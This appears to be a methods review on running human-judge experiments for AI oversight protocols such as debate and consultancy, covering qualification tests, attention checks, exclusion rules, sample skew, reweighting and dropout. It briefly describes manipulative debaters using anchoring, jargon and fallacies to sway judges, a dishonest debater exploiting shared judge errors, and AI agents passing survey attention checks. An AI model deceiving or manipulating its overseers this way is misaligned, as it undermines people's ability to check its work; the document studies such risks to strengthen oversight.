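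Meta used four tests to choose the people who helped train its Llama 2 model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing. Another had 31 questions about the quality of model responses, and candidates had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of them.

Both companies selected people partly for agreeing with their researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes OpenAI's labellers as an extension of the researchers, since their job was to apply the researchers' preferences. Selecting for agreement makes sense when a company wants a model to follow its own standards, but in an oversight experiment it could select judges who share the researchers' blind spots. Agreement with the researchers should therefore not replace a test that has established answers.

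Training may improve agreement as much as selection does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which labellers chose between four options and agreed with researchers 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. In a later project, labellers compared pairs of summaries and agreed with researchers 77% of the time. After correction for chance, this agreement rose from 17–28% in the early project to 54% in the later one, while agreement among researchers stayed at just under 50%. The later team gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and let them ask questions throughout. The tasks differed, so training may not explain the whole improvement.

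Some evidence also suggests that extensive training changes preference ratings less than one might expect. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared highly educated, trained annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs of responses. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a tie where the other had a preference. The comparison measured agreement, so it does not show whether the trained group would have been better at spotting false answers.

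There are few newer accounts. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies choose and prepare annotators, found no further information for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work. What laboratories do now may therefore differ from the published rules.

### Setting the pass mark

A short test often admits weak judges by luck. Suppose a test has *n* questions, the pass mark is *c*, and a candidate has the same probability *p* of answering each question correctly. The chance of passing is

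P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *c* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to get exactly *i* of the *n* questions right. The table applies this formula to two-option questions.

| Test | Guesser passes | Judge who is right 70% of the time passes | Judge who is right 90% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, pass mark 8 | 5% | 38% | 93% |
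| 10 questions, pass mark 9 | 1% | 15% | 74% |
| 20 questions, pass mark 16 | 0.6% | 24% | 96% |
| 40 questions, pass mark 32 | Under 0.01% | 11% | 98% |

Raising the pass mark on the ten-question test from eight to nine keeps out more weak judges but also rejects about a quarter of the best ones. A longer test with the same percentage pass mark keeps out more weak judges and rejects fewer good ones. Rejecting good candidates matters less when there are plenty of applicants. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) recruited people on Prolific to compare chatbot responses and required a score above 80% on ten examples, which means at least nine correct. Twenty-one people passed.

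The same ten-question test would be worse at excluding people who know too much. If researchers turned away anyone who got eight or more right, they would still admit 62% of the people who knew enough to answer such questions correctly 70% of the time.

Participants in the Prolific experiment typically spent seven minutes per question. At that rate, a ten-question test would take 70 minutes and a 40-question test nearly five hours. To limit the cost, researchers could give everyone ten questions and give another ten only to those who pass, with a pass mark of eight each time. About 86% of judges with 90% accuracy would pass both rounds, compared with only 15% of those with 70% accuracy.

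#### Regression to the mean

People who pass a test usually do somewhat worse on the next one, because some of them were lucky the first time. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Suppose 100 people take the ten-question test with a pass mark of eight. Of these, 20 are guessing, 50 are right 70% of the time and 30 are right 90% of the time. On average, about 48 will pass, including 19 from the 70% group and one guesser. Those who pass will average 89% on the test but 81% on a new set of equally hard questions.

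This drop can hide a protocol's benefit. If researchers took 89% as the judges' normal accuracy and the judges later scored 85% with an AI's help, the help would seem to have lowered their accuracy. Their real unaided accuracy was 81%, so the help raised it by four points. Researchers should therefore measure baseline accuracy on new questions not used for selection. If the same applicants took the 40-question test, those who passed would still average 89% on it, but they would fall only to 87% on new questions.

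### How selection changes the finding

In the simplest case, selecting better judges raises accuracy by the same amount in every condition and leaves the difference between conditions unchanged. But it can also make a real benefit harder or easier to detect.

A benefit is harder to detect when judges already score close to 100%. If selected judges score 95% in consultancy and 98% in debate, debate cuts their errors by more than half, but the difference is only three points. Researchers would need about 1,200 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They can avoid this by choosing harder questions, and they should report error rates as well as accuracy.

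Screening out people who cannot follow the arguments can make a benefit of debate over consultancy easier to detect. Suppose half the applicants score 50% in both formats, while the other half score 80% in debate and 70% in consultancy. Without selection, the averages are 65% and 60%, and detecting the five-point difference takes about 2,900 verdicts. If a test admits only the stronger half, the difference is ten points and about 600 verdicts are enough. This is a large reduction, even though researchers have to test twice as many people as they admit.

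Selecting participants for one quality may also change the pool in another way that affects the result. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were less confident at the start gained more from debate. A trial task that favoured confident people could therefore make debate look less useful than it would be for the original pool.

#### When to select

Researchers should finish selecting judges before randomly assigning them to conditions, and everyone should face the same test and pass mark. Otherwise, selection can make equally effective formats appear to differ. Suppose half the judges are right 80% of the time and half are right 60% of the time, whichever format they use. Both formats should average 70%. If researchers remove half of the weaker judges from the debate condition only, its average rises to 73%.

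With random assignment after selection, any remaining luck in the test scores affects every condition equally on average. Researchers can also group the people who passed by score and randomise within each group, so that no condition happens to get most of the strongest judges.

### How strict should selection be?

Strict selection is useful for showing what a protocol can do. If skilled, careful judges cannot catch a model's errors with the help of debate, average judges probably cannot either. Strict selection also makes sense if future overseers will face similar tests, as Meta's annotators did.

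Strict screening can make participants unrepresentative of real overseers, many of whom will be ordinary employees or members of the public who have passed no test of their judgment. A protocol that works for the best 6% of applicants, the share that Zhang and colleagues kept, might fail for most of the people who would use it. An employer might also struggle to find enough overseers who could pass.

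In most studies, researchers would do better to set a pass mark just high enough to exclude people who cannot follow the task, and to keep everyone's test scores. They can then see whether the protocol's benefit grows or shrinks with skill, which they could not learn from top scorers alone. Strict selection is better for an early study of whether a new protocol can work at all. In either case, researchers should publish the test, the pass mark, how many people took the test and how many passed, so that readers can tell how unusual the judges were.

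## Attention checks, comprehension checks and exclusion rules

Judges who pass a qualification test can still skim the debates in the experiment itself. Researchers therefore use *attention checks* to test whether people are reading, and *comprehension checks* to test whether they understood the instructions or the material. They then decide whose verdicts to exclude. A bad exclusion rule can bias the results, whereas careless judges would only have added noise.

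Liu and colleagues used most of these checks in a detective-story experiment at Brown University, which tested whether manipulative argument sways judges. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side kept returning to facts from its opening (anchoring), argued at greater length, used professional-sounding jargon or relied on a logical fallacy. The researchers kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models. Among the 369 judges left after 31 exclusions, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

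### Before the debate

Participants in the Brown study first had to say what their task was, which was to choose the side accusing the actual culprit. Anyone who got it wrong reread the instructions and tried once more, and a second mistake ended the session without pay. Prolific's *We've updated our attention and comprehension check guidance* similarly requires researchers to put comprehension checks at the start, allow at least two tries and never reject the people who fail.

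Allowing a second try wrongly excludes fewer people but makes it easier to pass by guessing. On a four-option question, someone who guesses twice without repeating an answer passes half the time. Two such questions would let through a quarter of guessers, and three an eighth. People who pass may still not stick to the task. Of the 242 Brown judges whose written reasons the researchers coded, 13 discussed only how well each side had argued, and 46 looked for clues that were not in the story.

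*Instructed-response items* tell people which answer to give, such as "slightly disagree". Some state the instruction plainly, while others hide it in a long paragraph. They catch people who click without reading, but Prolific warns that real people often skip text that looks unnecessary and still give good data. The polling company YouGov found that removing a line break from a check significantly improved pass rates among people on small screens. *Checking the Checkers* (Gordon and Cozzolino, 2024) reports that the type of check researchers use most is poor at separating attentive people from inattentive ones.

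An attention check works better as part of the task. *HireWatch* (2026), a study of AI and employment law, asked people on Prolific to choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200. Two of the items contained a note that they were not interview questions and an instruction to select them anyway. Participants who only skimmed for phrases that looked like interview questions would miss them. A debate study could include a similar check in a practice round, where an odd sentence would not interfere with the arguments being tested.

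AI agents can pass checks like these. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) found that small, freely available models passed their survey's attention checks every time. Open-ended checks may still help. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey answered simple attention questions in distinctive ways, and the researchers recommend including open-ended ones.

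### During the debate

A minimum reading time stops people from clicking straight through. The Brown timers were set for a reading speed of 600 words a minute, which held judges for at least 61 seconds on the shortest debate and 83 on the longest. A timer excludes nobody, and the only attentive people it delays are very fast readers, who have a short wait. But it can't make anyone read, and a judge can spend the time looking at a phone or asking a chatbot.

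Liu and colleagues also excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute, the top of the range they cite as typical for silent reading. This rule accounted for 29 of the 31 exclusions. The timers on the buttons allowed a faster pace than this, so a judge who pressed each button as soon as it became available would finish the study and get paid, but the researchers would discard the verdict. They defend the loose timers by arguing that clicking the moment a timer expires is a sign of poor reading. Setting the timers at 400 words a minute would have removed that signal but made nearly all of the exclusions unnecessary.

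Speed is an imperfect measure of reading. In *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, Rettig and Blom (2024) gave 4,026 members of a German panel a survey question whose text contained a hidden instruction to click a logo instead of answering. 79% clicked the logo when the text was 58 words long, but only 41% did when it was 347 words long. The Brown debates were longer still, at about 610 to 830 words, although the judges were paid to read them.

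Rettig and Blom compared this test with a reading-speed limit of 200 words a minute. About 10% of respondents exceeded the limit but still found the instruction. These people were disproportionately well educated and made up roughly a quarter of everyone the limit flagged. Another 7% stayed under the limit but missed the instruction. A limit of 400 words a minute would wrongly flag fewer readers but also catch fewer skimmers. It would also miss a person who leaves the page open while a chatbot reads it.

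### After the verdict

After choosing a suspect, the Brown judges answered a question about what had happened in the story. In the story about the missing quarterback, the right answer was that a student went missing. The wrong answers, the same for every story, were a cancelled meeting, a returned item and a written confession.

Only two of the 400 participants failed the check. Someone guessing among four options would fail three times in four, so two failures suggest that only about three people guessed. Nearly everyone may have read the debate, but a glance at the opening speech would have been enough to pass.

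A question about the last rebuttal would better test whether judges read the whole debate. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so some may have made up their minds early. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, so the gap could also come from differences between the stories. Harder questions may also wrongly flag attentive judges who forget a detail. A chatbot that has seen the debate will probably answer both easy and hard questions correctly.

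Written reasons can reveal verdicts that people entered by mistake. Recchia and colleagues noticed four in their Prolific experiment, but they were reading only conversations that had ended in a right answer, so they could find only mistakes that had made the answer right. Correcting only those would make the judges look less accurate than they were. Researchers who compare reasons with verdicts should therefore check every verdict, without knowing the condition or the right answer.

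An attentive participant can still give a bad reason for a verdict. One judge in the Brown study admitted to going with a gut feeling, because "I can identify with porter 3's demeanor", and accused the wrong suspect. Excluding that judge would hide the kind of mistake the study was meant to detect. Two researchers who coded the main reason for each verdict initially agreed on 80% of them, so an exclusion rule based on reasons would also depend on who applied it. Such a rule could miss participants who use a chatbot, since the chatbot can supply both the verdict and a matching reason.

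### How late exclusions bias a comparison

The *treatment* is whatever differs between the groups in an experiment, such as the format of the debate. Like a qualification test, a check taken before the treatment begins removes the same kinds of people from each group on average. If the check comes later, the treatment can affect who fails, and excluding those people may leave groups that are no longer comparable.

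Exclusions can bias a comparison between formats even when the same share of judges fails the check in each. Suppose debate and consultancy work equally well, with 68 of 100 judges right in each format, and the researchers exclude ten judges from each. The ten excluded from debate are skimmers, five of whom were right, while the ten excluded from consultancy are fast but careful readers, eight of whom were right. That leaves 63 of 90 judges right in debate (70%) and 60 of 90 in consultancy (67%), so debate appears to work better.

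*A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) describes a case in which two conditions had similar failure rates but different kinds of people failed. The researchers repeated a survey experiment about nuclear weapons and kept everyone's answers. In two of the conditions, 6.4% and 7.5% of people failed a question about what they had read, but women made up 25% of those who failed in one condition and 64% in the other.

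The speed rule in the Brown study could have had this effect because the debates differed in length. A judge who spent 100 seconds on the shortest debate would have read about 370 words a minute and stayed in, but one who spent 100 seconds on the longest would have read about 500 and been excluded. The two-minute minimum that Recchia and colleagues set for each question carries a similar risk because half of their participants had two extra arguments to read, which may have helped hurried people in that group to pass.

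Liu and colleagues do not report exclusions by condition, but they planned for 80 judges in each row of this table, so subtracting the number retained from 80 gives an estimate of how many were excluded.

| Manipulation | Planned | Analysed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Anchoring | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| Fallacies | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Jargon | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Extra length | 80 | 72 | 8 |

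These differences could easily be due to chance. The main result depends on which side used the manipulation, and exclusions were almost equal between the two sides, with 12 when the first speaker used it and 11 when the second speaker did.

The paper also gives no result with everyone included, which would be useful because the speed limit was not in the preregistration, a change the researchers disclose. The plan mentioned a comprehension check and an attention check but defined neither. But the published figures limit how much the exclusions could matter. Judges chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used the manipulation and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The 8.6-point shift is half of that 17.2-point gap.

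If the 23 judges excluded from the manipulated debates had split evenly between the suspects, restoring them would lower the shift to about 8.0 points. If all 23 had decided against the manipulated side, the shift would fall to 4.4 points and no longer be statistically significant. The second case is very unlikely, so the finding probably holds.

### Whether exclusion changes results

The largest body of evidence suggests that excluding respondents who fail attention checks usually changes results little. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) covers 66 data collections with 194,433 respondents, 40% of whom failed a check. The average treatment effect was 0.05 among all respondents and 0.06 among those who passed. Excluding those who failed made two effects statistically significant and two others non-significant, so the total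 stayed at 57 of 66.

People who failed the checks still paid some attention. Their average effect was 0.02, and 22 of the effects were significant in the expected direction within this group. Long paragraphs with a hidden instruction did not separate people who responded to the treatment from people who didn't. Blunt instructed-response items separated them modestly. *Manipulation checks*, which ask people what version of the material they saw, did best, but bias could explain part of that success, since a treatment that affects someone is presumably easier to remember.

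Exclusion may change results so little because the checks are inaccurate. Nakamura and Imai (2026) developed a correction for this in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*. It needs at least three checks and estimates how often each one is wrong from the pattern of agreement among them, assuming their errors are unrelated. They applied it to an experiment on whether a university should allow a Ku Klux Klan rally. Stressing public safety instead of free speech reduced support by 36 points among all respondents and by 40 among those who passed all four checks. The corrected estimate for attentive people was 48 points, though the confidence intervals overlap.

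In another experiment, on spotting false news, 66% of people correctly answered all three questions about a set of tips. Nakamura and Imai estimate that 84% had taken in the tips, which would mean that about half of those who failed had done so too. However, their method cannot detect AI respondents, because an AI that passes all three checks looks like an attentive person.

Exclusion reliably changes the makeup of the sample. In the German panel, women were more likely to pass than men, people over 48 more likely than those under 29, and new members more likely than those who had belonged for years. Pass rates also varied with education. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* warns that excluding people can bias an experiment when some factor affects both their attention and their answers, and recommends adjusting for that factor. Reasoning ability is an obvious candidate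 in an oversight experiment, and researchers who gave a qualification test will already have a score for it.

### What random answers cost

If a share *r* of judges in each format answers at random, the measured difference between formats is

measured difference = (1 − *r*) × true difference

In the earlier example, with true accuracies of 80% and 70% and a fifth of judges clicking at random, the ten-point effect shrinks to eight points. The sample needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so the smaller effect alone increases it by about 56% (1 ÷ 0.8² ≈ 1.56). Verdicts also vary more as accuracy approaches 50%, which brings the full increase to about 76%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 580 verdicts without random answers and 1,020 with them.

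Exclusion recovers some of this loss, but only if the check is accurate. The table assumes that a fifth of recruits answer at random. The imperfect check catches half of them and wrongly removes a tenth of the attentive judges.

| Policy | Random answers left | Measured difference | People to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 20% | 8.0 points | 1,020 |
| Exclude with an imperfect check | 12% | 8.8 points | 990 |
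| Exclude with a perfect check | 0% | 10.0 points | 730 |

The imperfect check saves about 30 recruits out of 1,020, which is a poor return for the risk of bias.

A hurried judge who reads the openings and skims the rest may side with whoever sounds more confident, as a busy overseer might, rather than answering at random. In a study of how often overseers would be fooled, excluding such judges could therefore make oversight look safer than it is, as strict selection could. The Brown study examined a similar question, but its paper does not report whether the 29 fast readers were easier to sway.

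### A defensible set of rules

Strict checks are best done before participants are assigned to conditions. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* tested having all participants read short passages and answer factual questions about them before the main experiment. Participants who answered well later showed stronger treatment effects, and adding the passages did not significantly change the treatment effects. The Brown study already gave all its judges the same short practice debate, so it could have added such a check just by asking a question about each side's argument and recording the answers.

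For a crowd-platform study comparing debate with consultancy, reasonable rules would be:

1. Before assignment, ask three questions about the instructions, with two tries at each, and two about a practice debate. Set the pass mark in a pilot, and let only those who pass continue.
2. During the task, use timers at about 400 words a minute instead of excluding fast readers afterwards. Offer an exemption to people who use screen readers.
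3. After the verdict, ask one question about each side's case and require a one-sentence reason. Use the answers to describe attention, not to decide who enters the main analysis.
4. Base the main result on every assigned person who gave a verdict, except where there is strong evidence of a duplicate account or an AI-written answer.
5. Preregister a second analysis that drops people who show two signs of inattention, such as finishing each speech the moment its timer expires and missing both questions about the arguments. One sign alone produces too many false alarms.
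6. Publish the number of people each rule removed from each condition, and give both results. If they disagree, treat the one with everyone kept as the finding and the other as a reason to run the study again with better checks before assignment.

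## Skew in language, education and demographics

Exclusion rules change the make-up of a sample that already differs from the general public. People choose to join crowd platforms and contractor pools, and those who do tend to be younger, better educated and more used to technology. This skew can make a study's accuracy figures wrong for the public, and in some cases it also changes the study's comparison of two formats.

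### Who is in the pools

The time of day a study opens can affect which countries its participants come from. In 2026, according to Sehgal and colleagues, Prolific had 101,954 active participants in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. When they opened a survey to all three countries during the British morning, without quotas, 71% of the 2,500 respondents lived in the UK, which has only 32% of the combined pool. The sample also had too few people with under 100 approved submissions. Researchers can avoid the country imbalance by setting a quota for each country or releasing places in batches through the day.

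Other pools cover fewer countries. CloudResearch's Connect concentrated on American participants when Hartman, Moss and colleagues (2023) described it, with plans to expand to other English-speaking countries.

The most consistent skew is towards more educated participants. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of social media comments, analysed 3,868 Americans from Prolific, who were more educated than American adults in general. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 61 people compared humans' and language models' proposed ways out of moral dilemmas. All 61 had a degree, and 26 had a postgraduate one. Most contractors in one sample also had degrees: 88 (82%) of the 107 Upwork freelancers who told Recchia and colleagues their qualifications.

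Older people are scarce among participants. *SCOOTER* (2025) used Prolific to test whether people notice manipulated images, and most of its participants were under 40, the median age it cites for developed countries. Of the 81 freelancers who gave Recchia and colleagues their age, 64 were under 40. South Africans were also noticeably overrepresented in *SCOOTER*.

Earlier research cited in *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a phishing email study run on Prolific, found that participants also know more about technology than most people. In a follow-up survey of 500 Prolific participants, Sehgal and colleagues found that 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly and 32% at least daily. That experience could make judges better at spotting a model's errors, or more willing to trust the model.

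Political balance is harder to measure, because people's political labels can differ from their opinions on specific issues. In *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), participants described themselves as spread evenly between left and right, but their answers on individual issues leaned liberal. The pattern appeared on Prolific and again among volunteers and Mechanical Turk workers. The choice of issues may explain some of the lean. Even so, a sample with equal numbers of self-described liberals and conservatives may not be balanced on the issues.

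AI laboratories publish little about their contractors. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper described its labellers as mostly young and mainly from the United States and South-East Asia, but the work has changed a great deal since then. It is therefore unclear how closely Prolific participants or British freelancers resemble the people who rate models today.

### How filters narrow the sample further

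Language filters can exclude people who could have done the task easily. Carro and colleagues admitted only people whose first language was English. Among the 110 freelancers who rated their English for Recchia and colleagues, 82 chose "native or native-level" and 24 chose "advanced", which meant speaking fluently and accurately in most situations, including at work. Only four rated themselves lower. A first-language filter would probably have excluded at least a quarter of this group, nearly all of whom had strong English. A short reading test would have been fairer and would also have caught native speakers who read poorly.

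Requiring participants to use a computer may make a sample less representative. Recchia and colleagues required a desktop or laptop for their Prolific experiment, which is sensible when people have to question a model for half an hour. But *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* found that heavier phone use largely explained why the more representative samples gave worse data. Excluding phone users may therefore improve the data by removing many of the people who made the sample representative. In the same study, two simple attention checks at the start improved the data considerably without making the samples less representative. For a short debate that people can read on a phone, those checks seem better than excluding phone users.

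Screening participants for experience can skew a sample on unrelated traits such as gender. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) asked people on Prolific to compare human and AI tutors, and required them to have a computer, fluent English and some teaching experience. Excluding a later batch open only to men, seven of the 28 participants were male.

### Accuracy and benefit

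A trait such as education can change how accurately people judge, how much a protocol helps them, or both. If it changes only accuracy, a skewed sample gives the wrong overall accuracy but the right difference between protocols, as long as the researchers assigned people at random. If it changes how much a protocol helps, the difference between protocols will also be wrong for any population with a different mix of people.

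Suppose 80% of a sample are graduates, who score 78% in debate, and the rest score 66%. The sample's average is

0.80 × 78% + 0.20 × 66% = 75.6%

In a population where 40% are graduates, the average would be

0.40 × 78% + 0.60 × 66% = 70.8%

The table adds two hypothetical versions of consultancy. In the first, debate helps everyone by 10 points. In the second, it helps graduates by 12 points and non-graduates by 2.

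| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Sample, 80% graduates | Population, 40% graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 78% | 66% | 75.6% | 70.8% |
| Consultancy, if debate helps everyone equally | 68% | 56% | 65.6% | 60.8% |
| Consultancy, if debate mainly helps graduates | 66% | 64% | 65.6% | 64.8% |

Both versions give debate a ten-point advantage in the sample. In the population, the advantage is still ten points in the first version but only six in the second. Someone who saw only the sample averages could not tell which version was true, so researchers should report results for each group in each format.

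### What the evidence shows

#### Native English

The clearest evidence on language is weak and comes from the freelancer experiment by Recchia and colleagues. In an exploratory analysis of the second of two waves, participants with native-level English assigned higher probabilities to the right answers (odds ratio 1.37, *p* = 0.036). An odds ratio of this size would raise a probability of 75% to about 80%. In the full sample, neither English nor experience of medicine, law or constructed languages made a significant difference (all *p* ≥ 0.26).

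The result for the second wave could easily be luck. That wave had only 39 people, perhaps ten of them without native-level English. Testing four background traits in two waves gave eight chances to find a significant association. If none of the traits mattered and the tests were independent, at least one test would still be significant about a third of the time. The null results are not strong evidence either, since only three of the 116 freelancers had ever learned a constructed language.

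Even a real association would not have shown that skill in English helps people check an AI's work. The analysis combined the probabilities people gave before seeing the model's answer with their final ones, so native speakers might have made better first guesses. About half of the freelancers also received research questions that the model had suggested. If these questions helped native speakers more than others, they would distort the comparison with the other half, but Recchia and colleagues did not test for this.

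#### Age, ethnicity and politics

Much larger studies have found demographic differences, but they measured people's preferences. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the United States through Prolific. Each participant held the same conversation with two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice, and said which they preferred.

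Age affected the rankings most. A model's rank among the 28 tested differed from its rank in the whole sample by an average of 2.8 places within age groups, 1.5 within political groups and 1.3 within ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Some of these differences may be noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably.

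These results don't show whether older people are better or worse at spotting false answers. The conversations had no answer key, so a participant who preferred a friendly model to a blunt one was not making a mistake. Two older datasets, DICES and PRISM, have the same limitation because they record what people of different backgrounds consider safe or desirable in a chatbot's replies. Preferences could still affect oversight if, for example, younger judges are more easily persuaded by a dishonest debater who writes in a style they like, but none of these studies tested that.

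#### Who benefits from a protocol

The best evidence that an intervention's effect depends on people's traits comes from outside AI. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) repeated experiments that underlie many behavioural policies, with more than 11,000 people from ten online panels and one in-person sample. The effects varied with four traits: *fluid intelligence* (skill at solving unfamiliar problems), *crystallized intelligence* (accumulated knowledge), attentiveness and experience. None of these is a demographic category, although education and age are probably related to some of them. Researchers who balance a sample by sex and ethnicity could therefore miss the traits that matter most.

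Debate experiments provide only weak evidence on whether results depend on who the judges are. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by 24 points among judges who began with a false belief about the general topic and by nine points among the others. With groups of 45 and 47 people, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if debate helped both groups equally.

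Evidence is scarce mostly because samples are too small. If 80% of a sample belongs to one group, detecting a ten-point difference in debate's advantage between the groups takes about 3,100 verdicts, versus about 2,000 for groups of equal size. Most oversight experiments have a few hundred judges, so finding no difference between graduates and non-graduates doesn't rule out a large one.

### Reweighting a sample

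*Reweighting* corrects an average by counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Each person's weight is

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

In the example above, each graduate gets a weight of 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.5, and each non-graduate gets 0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3. The weighted average is then 70.8%, the figure for the population.

The correction makes the result less precise, because it relies heavily on a few people. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision is

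effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

With 400 participants, the weights sum to 320 × 0.5 + 80 × 3 = 400, and their squares sum to 320 × 0.25 + 80 × 9 = 800. The effective sample size is 400² ÷ 800 = 200, so reweighting reduces precision as much as losing half the participants would. This is a good reason not to reweight when a study only compares two formats and everyone seems to benefit equally.

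#### When weights fail

Weights work badly for tiny groups. If people over 65 make up 20% of the population but only eight of the 400 participants, each of the eight gets a weight of ten, and a single changed verdict moves the overall accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The eight may also be unusual, since a 70-year-old who takes paid online studies is probably more comfortable with computers than most people of that age. Weighting can't make up for a group that is missing from the sample. Researchers can merge small groups, for example by combining everyone over 55, but they have to assume that people within the merged group judge alike.

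Unmeasured traits are a bigger problem. Suppose people who trust AI score 60% in consultancy and wary people score 70%, while both groups score 72% in debate. If 80% of the sample trust AI but only half of the public do, debate's advantage over consultancy is ten points in the sample and seven in the public. Weighting by education would not correct this if trust were equally common among graduates and non-graduates.

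Researchers can ask participants about trust in AI before the task begins, but they also need to know how common that trust is in the population. Census data don't include it. The best substitute is a national survey with a random sample and the same question, although attitudes to AI may change so quickly that the results are soon out of date.

Researchers also have to collect data on the traits they want to weight by. *SCOOTER* lists the core information that Prolific let researchers export in June 2025, including age, sex, ethnicity, nationality, languages and employment. Education is not on the list, so it is safer to ask about it in the study.

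### Quotas, representative samples and oversampling

A *quota* sets how many people to recruit from each group. Quotas are meant to prevent skew during recruitment, whereas weighting corrects it after the study. Prolific's "representative sample" uses quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, but it is not a random sample of the public because everyone in it chose to join Prolific.

The difference shows up in traits without a quota. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared one of these samples with the US census. The sample matched the census closely on age and sex and roughly on ethnicity and region, but its members were more educated and had lower incomes. A sample from the polling company Ipsos matched the census closely on all of these traits.

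Large samples may not fill their demographic quotas. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) aimed for 5,000 Americans matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. It got too many people aged 25 to 44 and too few over 65, because Prolific had trouble filling the rarer groups. A study of 400 people would probably fill them more easily.

Meeting every quota does not guarantee accurate results. In an older comparison of online samples, Pew Research Center found that how closely a sample matched the population's demographics did not strongly predict its accuracy. The samples that ranked second and third for demographic match gave the worst estimates. Prolific advertises representative samples at no extra cost, so a study of the general public has little reason not to use one. Researchers should still add a quota for education if they expect it to affect judging.

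*Oversampling* means deliberately recruiting a small group in a higher proportion than its share of the population. It is the best choice for testing whether a protocol helps some people more than others. In the example with 400 participants, recruiting 200 graduates and 200 non-graduates would compare the two groups as precisely as a sample of 625 with 80% graduates. Reweighting would also reduce precision much less. The weights would be 0.8 and 1.2, and the effective sample size would be about 385 instead of 200.

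The study of AI tutors used oversampling on a small scale. After recruiting 21 people, the researchers added seven men and seven people aged 50 or over. The final group of 35 was 40% male, but its median age was only 34.

Researchers can also balance a sample by discarding people at random from the larger group. Carro and colleagues did this when too many judges held the same general belief about a topic. Random deletion adds no bias within a group, but it wastes verdicts the researchers paid for that weighting could have kept.

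### The public or the workforce

Researchers can choose quotas and weights only after deciding which population to match. Some argue it should be the public, because AI systems affect everyone. Petrova and colleagues argue that a ranking from an unrepresentative sample hides real disagreements between groups. All three work for Prolific, which benefits when researchers want representative samples, but their argument is sound for questions of preference. If older people dislike a model that younger people love, a sample of young graduates misrepresents what the public wants.

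A dishonest debater could exploit a mistake that all the judges tend to make. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. This is a reason to choose judges who make different mistakes, but matching the panel to the census may not achieve that.

The opposing view is that oversight is a job, so a study should recruit people like those who will do it. An employer who hires only graduates to check an AI system's work needs the 78% from the example. Reweighting that figure to 70.8% would make the estimate worse, because it would count people the employer would never hire. Irving and Askell's comparison of alignment research with engineering supports this view, as does Recchia and colleagues' caution that the strong confirmation bias they found might not appear among expert judges.

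Matching participants to the future oversight workforce is difficult because nobody knows who the overseers will be. They might be doctors, lawyers, low-paid labellers in several countries, or ordinary people deciding whether to believe a chatbot. Researchers may be tempted to define the workforce as whoever was easiest to recruit. A sample of British graduates with native-level English is a poor guide to how labellers in the Philippines would perform, even if both groups do the same work.

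For questions with a right answer, the workforce is usually the better target, provided the researchers name the job and describe who does it before they recruit. The public is the right target when ordinary users are the overseers, or when the question is what an AI system ought to value. If the researchers have no job in mind, they can publish each group's accuracy in each format, so that a hospital or AI company can weight the results to match its own staff.

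## No-shows, dropout and uneven attrition

Quotas and weights deal with who joins a study, but the sample keeps changing after that. Some participants never turn up, and others leave before giving a verdict. *Attrition* is the loss of participants after researchers have enrolled them or assigned them to a condition. It always wastes some money, and it does more harm when the conditions lose different kinds of people.

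### Where people leave

Studies lose people at four points. Someone may accept an invitation and never start (a *no-show*), leave partway through a session, finish one session but not return for the next, or complete everything and then be removed under an exclusion rule. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations between people and an AI, gives an unusually full count of its losses for a single-session study on Prolific.

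| Stage | Lost | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the study | – | 1,082 |
| Never opened the survey | 192 | 890 |
| Left before the first attention check, or failed it | 20 | 870 |
| Did not complete the study | 186 | 684 |
| Withdrew or ran out of time on Prolific | 42 | 642 |
| Failed the second attention check | 9 | 633 |
| Had a silent, missing or incoherent conversation | 17 | 616 |

Only 57% of those who accepted reached the analysis, and no-shows accounted for 18%. The researchers think technical problems caused most of the later losses.

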